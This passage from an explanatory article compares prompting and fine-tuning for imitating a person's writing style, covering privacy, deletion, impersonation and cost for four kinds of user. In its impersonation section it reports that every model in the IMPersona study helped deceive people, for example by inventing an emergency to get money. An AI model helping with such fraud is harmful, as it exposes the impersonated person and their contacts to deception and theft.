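Prompting sends the provider a few samples with each request, while a hosted fine-tuning service receives the whole training set and usually stores the adapter too. Dana might be happy to send three harmless emails but unwilling to upload 500. Thinking Machines Lab promises never to train on customers' data, and *Who are you?* reports that the terms for Google's paid Gemini service rule out using prompts to improve Google's products. Such promises limit what a company may do with the emails, but the emails are still on its servers.

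Keeping the whole process on one's own computer or phone avoids this privacy risk. Some systems keep the texts on the device but send out numbers computed during training, and Geyko and colleagues note that people's data can be reconstructed from those numbers.

An adapted model can also reveal details from its training texts in the wrong setting. Tobias Weinberg, lead author of *I, Robot?*, has a speech impairment and types what he wants to say. His team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on seven months of his side of face-to-face conversations. During three months of daily use, the model occasionally suggested intimate details in situations where they didn't belong. The training method may have made this worse, because the team deliberately overfit the model so that it would pick up his habits. They did this by cutting every message after each word and training the model to complete it.

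Logging his conversations also changed how he spoke. Within two weeks he was avoiding swear words and dark jokes, and he once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team then filtered out messages that he didn't want to disclose or have the model repeat. As a result, the model was more polite than he was, so protecting his privacy conflicted with matching his style closely.

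Deleting an email is simple with a prompt. Dana removes it from her samples and from any saved notes or search index, and the next request doesn't contain it. Removing the email from a training set doesn't change an adapter already trained on it, so she has to delete the adapter, along with any copies and versions saved during training, and train a new one without that email. This is easy for a private adapter, but much harder if a company has used her emails to train parts that thousands of people share, as some methods between prompting and fine-tuning do.

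Training on a person's message archive can also expose private details about the other people in it. The archive used in *Who are you?* held 434,085 messages and involved 2,949 other people, and its owner had written only 39% of the messages. The researchers removed names and sensitive conversations, kept the raw messages on the owner's device, and had a moderator ready to stop any chat that leaked other people's details, though none did. Dana can go further by training only on what she wrote herself, but her emails may still mention a customer's illness or a colleague's divorce unless she removes such details.

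### Impersonation

Anyone who has received enough of Dana's emails can train an imitation of her. Panza needed only 75 emails to produce drafts that acquaintances usually found credible, and *IMPersona* reports spending less than $5 on computing for imitations that sometimes fooled family members. Every model in that study complied with requests to help deceive people, for example by inventing an emergency to get money.

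People impersonated others in writing before language models existed. Gupta and Ishihara describe criminal cases in which someone copied a victim's style in SMS messages to mislead investigators. A model makes this imitation easier and lets one person target many victims.

Dana's decision about her own adapter only modestly affects this risk, because a fraudster who has her emails can imitate her without her permission. A stolen adapter would save the thief some work, so she should protect it as she protects her inbox. It would help more if recipients stopped treating a familiar style as proof of identity. Nicolicioiu and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which let a recipient's software check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. Phoning the apparent sender before sending money serves much the same purpose.

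### Four users

**An occasional emailer** who sends ten messages a week should use a prompt with three to five samples, or just edit generic drafts. At $1 per million tokens, including 2,000 tokens of samples with each email would cost about a dollar a year. Even if an adapter saved 20 seconds on every email, it would take about a year to save the three hours spent preparing it. Fine-tuning would be reasonable if the emails couldn't leave the user's device and a small local model imitated the user's style badly from samples, or if an email program did the preparation automatically.

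**A specialist with a lot of jargon** mostly has a vocabulary problem, which a word list and retrieval can solve. A glossary of 200 terms at 15 tokens each adds 3,000 tokens to a request, which costs 0.3 cents at the same price. The specialist can correct an entry in seconds when a term changes, whereas an adapter would keep producing the old term until someone retrained it. Fine-tuning is worth testing if the specialist writes hundreds of similar reports a year and still has to fix the same style faults in every draft. If the reports contain patients' or clients' details, a local model may be necessary with either method.

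**An author with a large archive** has the strongest case for fine-tuning on style, because human readers preferred fine-tuned imitations of novelists and the training costs about as much as a few hardback books. An open model is the safer choice, since the author can keep both the model and the adapter. The author needs the rights to the texts and should compare the result, blind, with a current model that has long excerpts in its prompt. If the two are equally good, prompting is the better choice because it is easier to maintain. Some authors will find the tool worthless because they don't consider prose they didn't write to be theirs, however well it matches their style.

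People who use communication aids may gain the most. According to Weinberg and colleagues, people who type to speak usually manage 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in ordinary speech. Weinberg's own messages averaged 8.5 words, and he wrote about 93 a day. At 15 words a minute, a message of that length takes 34 seconds to type. Accepting a good suggestion after three words would save about 22 seconds, minus the time to read it. If fine-tuning led someone like him to accept suggestions for five more messages in every hundred, the time saved would make up for three hours of preparation in about three and a half months.

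The man in the study gains more than speed, because other people know him through the words on the screen. The study describes only his experience and didn't measure how much effort it took to check the suggestions. Someone who types with their eyes could save more effort with each good suggestion, but would also need more effort to correct a bad one. It makes sense to start with a prompt containing the person's usual phrases, then fine-tune a model if generic wording remains a problem. The model should only suggest text, and the user should be able to keep private conversations out of its training data.

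Fine-tuning depends on having enough of the person's writing to learn from. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes a similar limit for synthetic voices based on recordings, which aren't an option for many people who have never reliably used speech. Someone new to typing has few texts to train on, so a prompt they can correct as they go is the better choice until they have written more. Fine-tuning would also be the wrong choice for anyone who, like Weinberg, started censoring themselves because the device was keeping a record, and who minded that more than the slow typing.
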